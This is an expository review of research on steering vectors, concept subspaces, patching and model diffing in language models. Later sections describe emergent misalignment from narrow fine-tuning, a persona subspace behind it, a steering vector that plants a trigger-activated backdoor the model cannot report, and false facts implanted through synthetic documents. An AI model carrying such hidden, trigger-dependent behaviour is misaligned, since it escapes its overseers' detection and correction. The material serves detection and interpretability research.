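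The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task, although they need far more training.

The difference of means may have done so well at detection because it doesn't require estimating the covariance matrix. The filter does, and that matrix has more than 8 million separate entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A modest number of examples per concept gives a much better estimate of the means than of the covariance. So although the filter is the right formula for detection, a badly estimated filter can make larger errors than the difference of means.

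Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied why a direction that detects a concept may fail to steer. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately

σ(Jv)·σ(r)·Corr(r, Jv).

J converts the push into changes in the scores of all next tokens, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is large if the push changes the scores at all. The second, responsiveness, is large if the concept's tokens are neither very unlikely nor already certain, and it doesn't depend on v. The third, alignment, is positive if the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to the others.

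Across 50 concepts and four models, differences of means had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations. This fits Fel and colleagues' suggestion about quiet coordinates. A probe can rely on directions that the rest of the network doesn't use, as long as they help to predict the label.

Shafran and Geva then trained new probes that could only use the 128 directions to which each model's output was most sensitive. The median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the properties that make a direction good for detection differ from those that make it good for steering, though detection accuracy fell only slightly. The improved probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, which requires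 no such restriction.

The formula also shows why token position matters. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the researchers added a difference-of-means vector for "green" at different tokens. The output was more than three times as sensitive to a push at the last token as at earlier ones. But the alignment was only 0.14 at the last token, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", so the estimated effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green".

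Whether steering can match prompting seems to depend on the kind of concept. Xenos and colleagues report these scores for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2 for AxBench and from 0 to 100 for the rest:

| Method | AxBench | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
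| Xenos and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Many AxBench concepts are specific topics, which a model can easily include when told to. The plain difference of means got less than half of prompting's score on AxBench, but beat it on truthfulness, personality and emotion. This advantage is partly specific to Gemma. On emotion, the difference of means scored lower than prompting in both other models, with 58.6 against 74.3 in Llama and 61.9 against 66.3 in Qwen. The comparison also somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned its strength for each concept but used only one short instruction for prompting. A prompt revised as carefully might have done better.

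## How many directions a concept occupies in activations

A difference of means is a single vector, so it gives one direction however the network represents the concept. Computing it can't show that one direction is enough to capture the concept. For example, researchers first described refusal in language models as a single direction and later as several.

### Tests of dimension

The individual contrast pairs contain more information than their average. One can subtract the activations within each pair, stack the differences as the rows of a matrix, and inspect its singular values. If half of the pairs differ by (2, 1) and half by (2, −1), the difference of means is (2, 0) because the second components cancel. The matrix still has 20% of its squared length along the second axis, with the other 80% along the first.

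A second direction in the stack of differences may not belong to the concept, because noise and properties that vary from pair to pair, such as topic, also add directions. A control stack, made from pairs that differ in wording but not in the concept, shows how many directions to expect without the concept. The number of pairs also limits the count, since twelve differences can't span more than twelve directions.

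Another test is to project the direction out and check whether a new classifier can still detect the concept. With a linear classifier, every two-valued concept would look one-dimensional, because removing the difference of means hides the concept from all linear classifiers on those data, as in LEACE. The test is informative when the classifier is non-linear, when the concept has more than two values, or when it is run on new examples whose averages differ in another direction.

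One can also check whether the concept still acts on the model's behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this by comparing a direction with everything outside it. The experiment adds steering vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model detected 242 of the concepts in at least 32% of attempts. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the other concepts from the average for these 242. They then swapped either the component along this difference or the remainder between detected and undetected concepts:

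| Vector | Detected concepts | Undetected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along the difference swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Swapping the component along the mean difference and swapping the remainder each closed between 38% and 47% of the gap between the two detection rates. If only the mean difference mattered, the first swap would have exchanged the two rates and the second would have had no effect. One direction is therefore not enough, but the swaps can't show how many are needed because the remainder has thousands of dimensions.

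In the same experiment, the opposite vectors A − B and B − A both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of detected concepts. A score that rises along one direction can't produce this result, but a model that responded to the size of the component along that direction and ignored its sign could. The result is therefore better evidence against a linear readout than against a single dimension.

Patching tests whether a subspace is sufficient. It copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If P projects onto the subspace, the new activation is

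h_new = h_old + P(h_source − h_old).

Replacing P with I − P copies the complement, which is everything outside the subspace. Both versions are necessary because, if the model stores the same information both inside and outside the subspace, patching the subspace may restore the behaviour even though patching the complement would work just as well.

### One axis or many from the same examples

Conceptors show how much the number of directions can depend on the method. A conceptor is a filter that keeps some directions of an activation almost whole and shrinks others. It is the matrix

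C = R(R + λI)⁻¹,

where R is the average of xxᵀ over the activations x, measured from a chosen centre, and λ is a positive number. If the activations have an average squared component of r along one of R's main directions, the filter keeps a fraction r/(r + λ) of that component. With λ = 1, it keeps 80% where r = 4 and 20% where r = 0.25.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, work out what happens when one fits a conceptor to two opposing sets of texts. If one uses only the two averages, they lie at δ/2 and −δ/2 from their midpoint, where δ is the difference of means. Then R = ¼δδᵀ, which has rank one, and the conceptor has a single axis along δ. If one uses all the individual activations, with equal weight on each set, the result is

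R = R_w + ¼δδᵀ,

where R_w is the average covariance within the sets. Varied texts give R_w many directions, so the conceptor has many axes.

The number of directions found depends on what goes into the calculation. The difference between two averages is always a single direction, while varied examples will nearly always give several, even if the concept has only one dimension. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues caution that the extra directions may reflect topic or wording.

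To find out what the extra directions contribute, they tested five models on sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. Each time, they left out one group of texts, such as the reviews from one website, and fitted conceptors to the rest. Keeping 20 axes instead of one preserved more of the left-out activations' squared length, by 7.2 percentage points for sentiment, 13.2 for depression and 15.1 for political stance. Some increase was certain, because 20 axes can't retain less than the strongest one alone. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with neutral sentences on the same topics. For sentiment and politics, subspaces from opinionated sentences did better than those from equally many neutral ones in all 40 settings, so the extra directions probably contain more than topic.

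Texts written using more directions did not express the target more strongly than those using one, however. When a judge compared filtered texts with unsteered ones, the full conceptor produced the stronger expression of the target 47.1% of the time, and a version with one axis did so 50.1% of the time. Adding the difference of means did so 13.4% of the time, and prompting 74.4%. In a separate test on edited activations, amplifying along 20 axes strengthened both sides of the contrast in all 30 conditions, while amplifying along one axis did so in 10. That test used a classifier to score the activations and did not evaluate any text. Describing how a concept varies may take more directions than changing what a model writes.

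### Circles and other concepts with several values

If a concept has k values, the average activations for those values can differ along up to k − 1 directions. Two values give one direction and seven can give six, though averages that form a regular pattern may need fewer. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some concepts need more than one dimension. The best-known example is the days of the week, which tend to form a circle in a model's activations.

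If Monday is at angle 0 on such a circle and each following day is 51.4 degrees further round, the offset from each day to the next points in a different direction. The seven offsets add up to zero, so the average difference between a day and the next is the zero vector, however well the model represents the order of the days. Opposites caused the same problem for word analogies, but with two steps leading back to the start instead of seven.

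Contrasting the weekend with the working week gives a direction that points midway between Saturday and Sunday. But Friday and Monday have the same value along it, as do Thursday and Tuesday. A researcher who looked only at this direction could call it a weekend direction and miss that the days of the week lie on a circle.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subspaces steer better than single directions for six concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The researchers had GPT-5 write sentences that end in one of the values, and recorded the activation just before the last word. One of their methods extends the difference of means by subtracting the average activations for every pair of values, stacking the differences and keeping the leading singular directions. They sampled points from the resulting subspace, centred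 on the concept's average activation, and moved the model's activations towards each point while it answered unrelated questions. A language model judged how well the answers expressed the concept and followed the instructions, how fluent they were and how many different values they covered. The final score runs from 0 to 2.

In Gemma-3-1B, the subspace from pairwise differences scored 1.59 on average, compared with 1.04 for a single difference between texts with and without the concept. This gap isn't strong evidence that the concepts need several directions, because scores stayed roughly level as the subspaces grew from 1 direction to 16. The subspaces were also centred on the concept's average activation, whereas the single direction started from zero. Sampling around that average in all directions, without any subspace, scored 1.39, so about two thirds of the advantage in this model could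 come from the starting point. Sampling this way did much worse in the other three models, where the choice of directions must have mattered more.

For the days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the averages for the seven days and sampled points from the curve. Three of the models gave these scores:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
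| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| One difference of means | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Subspace from pairwise differences | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Closed curve | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

A flat subspace that contains a circle also contains its interior, where a point need not represent any particular day. Steering along the curve avoids the interior. It worked clearly better than steering within the subspace in Gemma, worse in Llama, and about equally well in Qwen. Steering with days evidently benefits from more than one direction, but it is less certain that following the circle itself helps.

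### A task in 73 of 4,096 dimensions

The most striking patching result comes from *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, followed by a question. The prompts covered 34 relations, and corrupted versions broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers among the examples.

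They looked for the relevant subspace at layer 30 of the network. They computed how the activations at the end of the prompt vary together with the output vectors of the correct answers, took the singular value decomposition, and kept the fewest directions that account for 98% of the squared singular values. This gave between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. They then patched activations from the intact prompts into the corrupted ones:

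| What they patched | Correct answers | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The complement, 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The subspace, 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Intact prompt, no patching | 66.0% | 100% |

In another test, they patched in the activation for a different relation. The model then gave that relation's answer 58.8% of the time when they patched only the part in the subspace, and 2.3% of the time when they used a random subspace of the same size. The random subspace is a weak control because 73 random directions contain, on average, less than 2% of an activation's squared length.

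The evidence that the subspace represents the *task* is weaker. Layer 30 is near the output, and the researchers chose the directions for their relation to the output vectors of the answers. The patched activation also came from a prompt with the same question, so it may have contained the answer. The subspace has 73 dimensions, but the averages for 34 relations can span at most 34, so more than half of the dimensions must distinguish things within a relation, such as Paris from Rome. Patching in an activation from a different question about the same relation would help show whether the subspace contains the task or the answer. The model should answer the question in its own prompt correctly if the subspace contains the task, and give the answer to the other question if it contains the answer.

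The complement of the 73-dimensional subspace also carries useful information. Tang and colleagues started from a prompt without examples and added only the change that examples had caused in the complement. Accuracy was 39% when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from twelve. Adding only the change in the subspace gave 51% and about 66%. The zero in the table therefore applies only to one way of corrupting the prompt.

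### Concepts in quiet directions

Choosing directions by size, as in a 98% threshold, assumes that the large ones matter. This is reasonable when the sizes come from the concept's own differences, but riskier when they come from some other set of vectors. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) found that concept directions in activations tend to lie away from the directions in which a model's output vectors vary most.

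Acharya and colleagues ordered the main directions of the output matrix, which contains every token's output vector, from highest to lowest variance. They measured how the squared length of a concept direction is distributed across these directions. Their score is negative if most of it lies in low-variance directions, and zero if it is spread in proportion to the variance. They tested differences of means at the final layer for 27 word-level concepts, such as plurals and languages. The average score was −0.28, and it was negative in all 17 models.

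Chance would explain a large part of this. If a few directions contain most of the variance, a random vector will have nearly all its length in the others. Random vectors in these models scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Compared with random vectors in the same model, concept directions lay further towards low variance in 13 of the 17 models. The average difference was 0.08, much smaller than the headline figure.

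Subtracting averages could produce such an effect by itself, because it cancels large shared components. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, which don't involve this subtraction. These also scored below zero, between −0.17 and −0.28, but scores for random vectors cover the same range, so these results are weaker support than they seem.

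A concept lies in low-variance directions of the output matrix when it appears as a difference between activations, but in high-variance directions when it appears as a difference between output vectors. In four models, the researchers subtracted the output vectors for pairs of words, such as "king" from "queen", and averaged the results for each concept. The average score was about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random pairs of words.

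The theory behind the causal inner product predicts something like this, because it matches a difference g between output vectors with an activation difference proportional to C⁻¹g, where C is the covariance of the output vectors. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks a vector along high-variance directions and stretches it along low-variance ones. If the variances are 4 and 0.25 and g = (2, 1), then C⁻¹g = (0.5, 4), and the share of squared length in the high-variance direction falls from 80% to 1.5%. However, Acharya and colleagues also used the covariance to carry concepts from one language to another, and covariances with random directions in place of the real ones worked just as well. The explanation is plausible but has little independent support.

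Compressing activations by keeping only the output matrix's leading directions may discard much of a concept. Acharya and colleagues extend this warning to principal component analysis in general. Their measurements support that less directly, because they measured the variance of the output vectors, and activations may vary most in other directions. The warning also doesn't apply to the leading singular directions of stacked concept differences, because the singular values there measure variation in the concept itself. It is best to measure how much of the concept direction would remain before discarding any components.

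Low-variance directions may be preferable for steering. The researchers split concept vectors into their parts along the top and bottom tenth of directions by variance, then added each part separately to the activations. In four of five models, the high-variance part damaged the text more. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised perplexity by 383%, compared with 223% for the low-variance part. But the researchers chose which steering strengths to count after seeing the results, and didn't test whether the low-variance part still expressed the concept as well.

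### A persona subspace

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

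Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, proposes that fine-tuning on bad examples draws on a representation of reckless characters that the model already has. To look for it, he used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning, with questions about medicine, finance, sports and code. For each question, he

1. let the model write a response under a neutral system prompt,
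2. ran the model over this response twice, once after a system prompt that described a dangerously reckless writer and once after one that described a careful writer,
3. averaged the activations over the tokens of the response in each run, and subtracted one average from the other.

The response is identical in both readings, so the difference in activations can't come from the response's text. This removes the confounds of tone, length and subject that affect persona vectors built from two different answers. But the activations at each response token can still depend on the system prompt, so the difference may include information about the prompt's wording as well as the persona.

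For each subject area, Nadaf stacked 288 differences, one for each of 12 questions at each of 24 layers, and kept the four leading singular directions. The stacks had stable ranks between 2.0 and 2.3, so the strongest direction in each held only 43% to 50% of the squared length.

The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between their matched directions, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. The four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513. Random subspaces of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions would have an overlap of 4/5,120 = 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times chance. High overlap is not unique to personas, though. By the same measure, contrasts between topics overlapped at 0.455 and contrasts between writing styles at 0.801. Contrasts computed from the same model with the same recipe seem to overlap substantially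 whatever they are about.

The persona subspaces might therefore have been just another measure of style. Nadaf combined the four subspaces for each type of contrast into a shared core of rank 8. About 82% of the persona core lay outside the style core, and about 90% lay outside the topic core. The persona core's overlap with the style core was 0.182, still more than a hundred times chance, so the persona is distinct from style but not independent of it.

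He then tested whether the subspace matters for behaviour, using a rank-4 version of it at each of three layers. A language model rated the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
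| Random subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, highest usable strength | 45.4% |

The projection also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The score for how well the model had learned its narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may have stayed well behaved in general because it never learned to give bad advice. Nadaf acknowledges that he can't tell whether the projection removed misalignment or the ability to represent any bad character. Projecting out the random control subspace is also probably a milder intervention, because it has the same rank as the persona subspace but likely contains a much smaller part of each activation.

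Projecting the subspace out of a model that had already learned the bad behaviour removed only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may lie in other directions, or projection may be less effective after the model has learned the behaviour. The experiments don't show that four directions are needed, because Nadaf fixed the rank in advance.

Attempts to remove the persona through the weights failed. When he projected the subspace out of every weight update during training, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection. He also tried three edits after training:

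- He tried to remove the general disposition while keeping the ability to portray a bad author, but the ability suffered more than the disposition.
- He subtracted the persona component from the weight change. It made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.
- He projected the subspace out of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. The bad behaviour returned at the same steering strength as before the edit, and about 97% of the persona subspace had formed again within the directions he had cleared.

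All three edits applied directions from activations directly to the weights. These directions overlapped with the ones fine-tuning had changed only about as much as expected by chance, so the failures don't rule out that editing better-chosen weight directions could work.

One independent researcher conducted the whole study on one model. Nadaf cites one related experiment, in which Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt applied the same kind of projection to models of two other sizes and also found less misalignment. But when they moved activations away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of projecting it out, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the constant push.

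## What a weight difference does to activations

Nadaf's persona directions made up only 0.3% of the weight change from fine-tuning, but they mattered a lot in the activations. A small part of a weight change can have a large effect because the effect depends on the inputs as well as on the size of the change.

### From a matrix to a shift

When fine-tuning changes a layer's matrix from W to W + ΔW, the output for an input x shifts by ΔWx. For a rank-one change, ΔW = σuvᵀ, this shift is σ(v·x)u, which always lies along u, so x affects only its size and sign. If v·x is always close to 5, the change adds roughly 5σu to every output, just as a fixed steering vector would. If v·x is near 0 on ordinary text and 5 after a trigger phrase, the change adds that vector only after the phrase.

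Most real changes fall somewhere in between. Let m be the average input. Then

ΔWx = ΔWm + ΔW(x − m).

The term ΔWm is the same for every input, so it is a steering vector contained in the weight change. The other term depends on the input and averages to zero. For a rank-one change, the constant term makes up

(v·m)² / [(v·m)² + Var(v·x)]

of the average squared shift. This is 96% if v·x has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and 4% if the two numbers are swapped.

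Training on uniform texts is likely to produce a sizable constant term, because it can add a rank-one piece to the weight difference whose input direction is the component the texts share. Any other text with that component will also trigger the shift.

A very small part of the weight change can produce most of the shift in activations. For example, a change might have one piece of size 1, for which v·x is typically 30, and many other pieces whose squared sizes add up to 300, for which v·x is typically 0.5. The first piece makes up only 0.3% of the squared size of the change, but it contributes 900 to the squared shift, while all the others together contribute 75.

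In a deep network, the input has usually changed too, because fine-tuning also altered earlier layers. If the input shifts by δ, the output shifts by

ΔWx + Wδ + ΔWδ.

The middle term uses the original weights, which may turn an upstream shift in another direction into a shift along u. An activation can therefore move along u even if no layer's ΔW writes to u. This could be why behaviour didn't change when Nadaf removed the persona component from the weight change, though he didn't test this explanation.

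### Adapters that act as steering vectors

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes LoRA adapters that behave much like the constant case. The paper studies how a model can use facts that its training data only implies. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to various real cities can then name the city. Another model, trained to pick the risky option in a series of choices, then describes itself as a risk-taker.

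Researchers trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector each adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or -1, meaning they pointed in almost the same or opposite directions. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, so its rank didn't force this result.

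The absolute cosines show that the shifts lie along a common line, but not whether their sign and size are constant. If v·x were 5 at half of the tokens and −5 at the other half, every absolute cosine would still be 1, but the average shift would be zero.

A better test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues extracted one from the adapter's shifts, scaled it to the adapter's average strength, and added it regardless of the input. When the model had to learn the function 3x + 2, the fixed vectors worked in early layers, but less consistently than the adapter, and they generalised less well. So at least in this case, much of the adapter's effect comes from the constant part of its shifts.

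They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor task below. In the city and function tasks, though, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens, so the vector supplied the content but did not determine when to apply it.

Some of the extracted vectors had a recognizable meaning. For a model that had learned to play it safe, the words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Kannada, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions had no obvious meaning.

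Surprisingly, a single vector gave the model a backdoor, making it choose riskily if the prompt contained a trigger and safely otherwise. The vector was added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and it worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Adding the same vector every time can have a conditional effect because later layers are not linear. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger if there is one, and that the information attention copies from the trigger makes a risky choice more likely. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the original attention queries at that token in all layers, which supports this explanation. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

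### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare the two kinds of edit more generally. They start with the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In many current models it computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To first order, a small change in the three matrices shifts the output by ΔW_d m plus terms that contain ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. Adding a small vector Δh to the input gives the latter terms, with W_gΔh in place of ΔW_g h and W_uΔh in place of ΔW_u h, but no term corresponding to ΔW_d m. Adding a vector after the MLP can supply that term.

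The match is only approximate, although the paper calls it an "equivalence". To reproduce the fine-tuned MLP exactly by steering its input, one Δh would have to satisfy both W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. W_g and W_u usually have several times more rows than columns, so there are far more equations than unknowns, and generally no exact solution. Adila and colleagues note that the whole analysis may break down when the changes are large.

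They recommend steering the residual stream after the whole layer, since the MLP accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's output in the model they measured. At that point, the ideal shift for any input is simply

h_fine-tuned − h_original.

A learned adapter can only approximate the effect of a weight difference on activations, and the changes it can approximate differ between fine-tuning and steering. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The output has slope 2 for positive inputs and slope 1 for negative ones. Fine-tuning the weight on F changes only the slope for positive inputs, because the x term bypasses F. Steering that multiplies the output by a number changes both slopes in proportion. Combining the two methods can produce almost any pair of slopes. Steering with a fixed vector changes neither slope, because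 it only adds a constant.

In practice, the fixed vector does better than this example might suggest. With an input-dependent adapter at every layer, the average accuracy of four models on six benchmarks came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. With one fixed vector per layer, the gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. The fixed vectors nearly matched fine-tuning on some tasks, but in Qwen 3 4B they fell 11.8 points short on ListOps, a test of evaluating long nested expressions. A small average gap is less impressive if fine-tuning had improved the model only slightly.

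### Reading the difference between two models

The ideal shift of Adila and colleagues is also something one can measure. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract the activations:

δ(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x).

Because the text is identical, any difference in activations must come from fine-tuning. This comparison is a basic form of model diffing, the study of what changes inside a model during training.

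Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how much one can learn from the average of δ on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F.
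- Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also produces emergent misalignment.
- Six had learned a game in which they give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One had learned to love cats from training on nothing but number sequences.

The Activation Difference Lens measures δ halfway through the network and averages it over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. It then turns the averages into words in two ways. The logit lens treats an average as if it were a final activation and computes which tokens would be likely as a result. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt in which every word is followed by a copy of itself, so that the model tends to "repeat" the inserted vector as a word.

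Patchscope gave clearer results. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. The relevant tokens included "stocks" and "investments" for the model with risky financial advice, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the model with a preference for cats.

The researchers also added the average difference back to the fine-tuned model's activations, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. The model then responded to unrelated requests with text that resembled its training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

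To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could put a limited number of questions to the original and fine-tuned models. A control agent got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the lens results. Another language model graded the conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly means finding the general topic and higher grades require details:

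| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's claim that the lens is "over 30 times better" at finding details compares 30% with 1%, so that ratio depends on very few successes. The figures for the general topic are more reliable. The lens was least needed for the word game, because those models readily reveal that they are playing it.

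The trace is also strong compared with the effects of other training. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the pre-trained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent did about as well as before.

### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

Averaging δ over ordinary text keeps only the constant part of the shift. Minder and colleagues think this part is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by making baking-related words more likely in every context, because the training data has no text on other subjects where this would increase the error.

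They tested this by patching false-fact models, resetting the activations along the average difference to the original model's values. If the explanation is right, patching should increase the error on the fine-tuning data and reduce it on ordinary text. It did both in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma, the error rose on the fine-tuning data, but it also rose slightly on ordinary text.

This test has a better control than most. A random vector may have little effect because later layers don't use its direction, so the researchers used differences between activations at two random positions in chat text, which are more likely to lie in directions the model uses. Resetting those directions had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. It did more harm in Gemma, apparently because fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that mixing in the original values was itself disruptive.

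If uniform data causes the trace, varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Even 4,000 samples reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. The added text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. Belief fell most in Llama, so part of the reduction in its trace may be due to weaker learning. In Qwen and Gemma, belief fell much less than the trace did.

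These results limit what one can conclude from narrowly fine-tuned models, which researchers often use as stand-ins for models with naturally acquired flaws. When Minder and colleagues applied their lens to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of it. Training on a broader subject area left weaker traces that were still partly readable. Uniform training data may likewise explain why an adapter writes along a single line or a trait shows up in just a few directions. Ordinary training teaches many things at once, and most of them should apply only in certain contexts, so more of the change will be in the context-dependent part that averaging removes.

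### When the baseline contains the signal

The trace on unrelated text can also spoil a difference of means. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) wanted fine-tuned models to describe their own hidden behaviour. For each model, they computed a behaviour direction as the difference between its average last-token activations on its training prompts P and on neutral prompts N. They then trained a LoRA adapter that keeps the activations aligned with this direction while the model answers questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?"

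A model's activation on a prompt is the original model's activation plus the change δ from fine-tuning. The difference between the two sets of prompts therefore has three parts:

h_ft(P) − h_ft(N) = δ(P) − δ(N) + [h_orig(P) − h_orig(N)].

The task trace, δ(P), is the change fine-tuning made to activations on the training prompts, and the neutral trace, δ(N), is the change it made on the other prompts. The term in brackets, the base prompt delta, is the difference between the original model's activations on the two sets of prompts. It includes differences in topic and format, which have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

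Suppose fine-tuning moves activations by (3, 0) on the training prompts and the base prompt delta is (0, 1). If the neutral trace is zero, the difference is (3, 1), and 90% of its squared length lies in the direction of the learned behaviour. If the neutral trace is (2.5, 0), the difference is (0.5, 1), and the share falls to 20%. The subtraction therefore works less well when the behaviour has spread more widely.

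Kutsyk and Zieliński encountered this with a model that had learned to answer requests like "Name a place related to the number 91" with former German cities such as Danzig. It had also begun to bring up German nationalism in other conversations. The fine-tuned model's activations seemed to carry this "Germanness" even on neutral prompts, so subtracting the neutral activations cancelled it. For this model alone, they took the neutral activations from the original model, which removes δ(N) from the formula and leaves the task trace plus the base prompt delta.

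The replacement only partly solved the problem. A language model judged that 13 of 500 self-reports described the general nationalist tendency, compared with 37 for an earlier method that uses one adapter for all models. Across all eight fine-tuned models, however, the new method produced at least one correct description for 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for the earlier method. The behaviour direction matters, because training towards a random direction produced no correct reports.

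The Activation Difference Lens reads δ(N), the quantity that cancelled the signal here. Some methods treat δ(N) as the signal and others as a baseline, so it makes sense to measure it before subtracting it. The training data alone doesn't show whether neutral activations will carry the signal. The German-cities data contained no ordinary examples, which fits the overfitting explanation, but the data for a model trained to give false answers to trivia questions contained none either, and Kutsyk and Zieliński found no comparable signal in that model's neutral activations.

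One could also subtract the original model's activations on the same training prompts, which would isolate δ(P) and remove the base prompt delta as well.

### Subtracting output scores

Mixing in ordinary text weakens the average shift, but the model's output may still show evidence of the fine-tuning. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the two models' scores for every possible next token, rather than between their activations. At each position in ordinary text, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then count how often each token appears across all the lists. They suggest using 30 positions from each of 1,000 texts.

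Counting can detect changes that averaging misses. If fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" by 5 in a fifth of contexts and lowers it by 1.25 in the rest, the average change is zero. But "cake" could still appear in a fifth of the lists, which is enough to stand out among tens of thousands of tokens.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment, varying the amount of ordinary text from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, their method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and agents that used its results scored higher. Mixing evidently makes the trace harder to find with an average activation but doesn't erase it.

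They also grouped tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model that had learned false facts about both baking and code comments, one group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of programming words. A third contained fragments of all-caps words from the headings of the synthetic documents. The format of the training data was as visible as its content, and the grouping separated the two.

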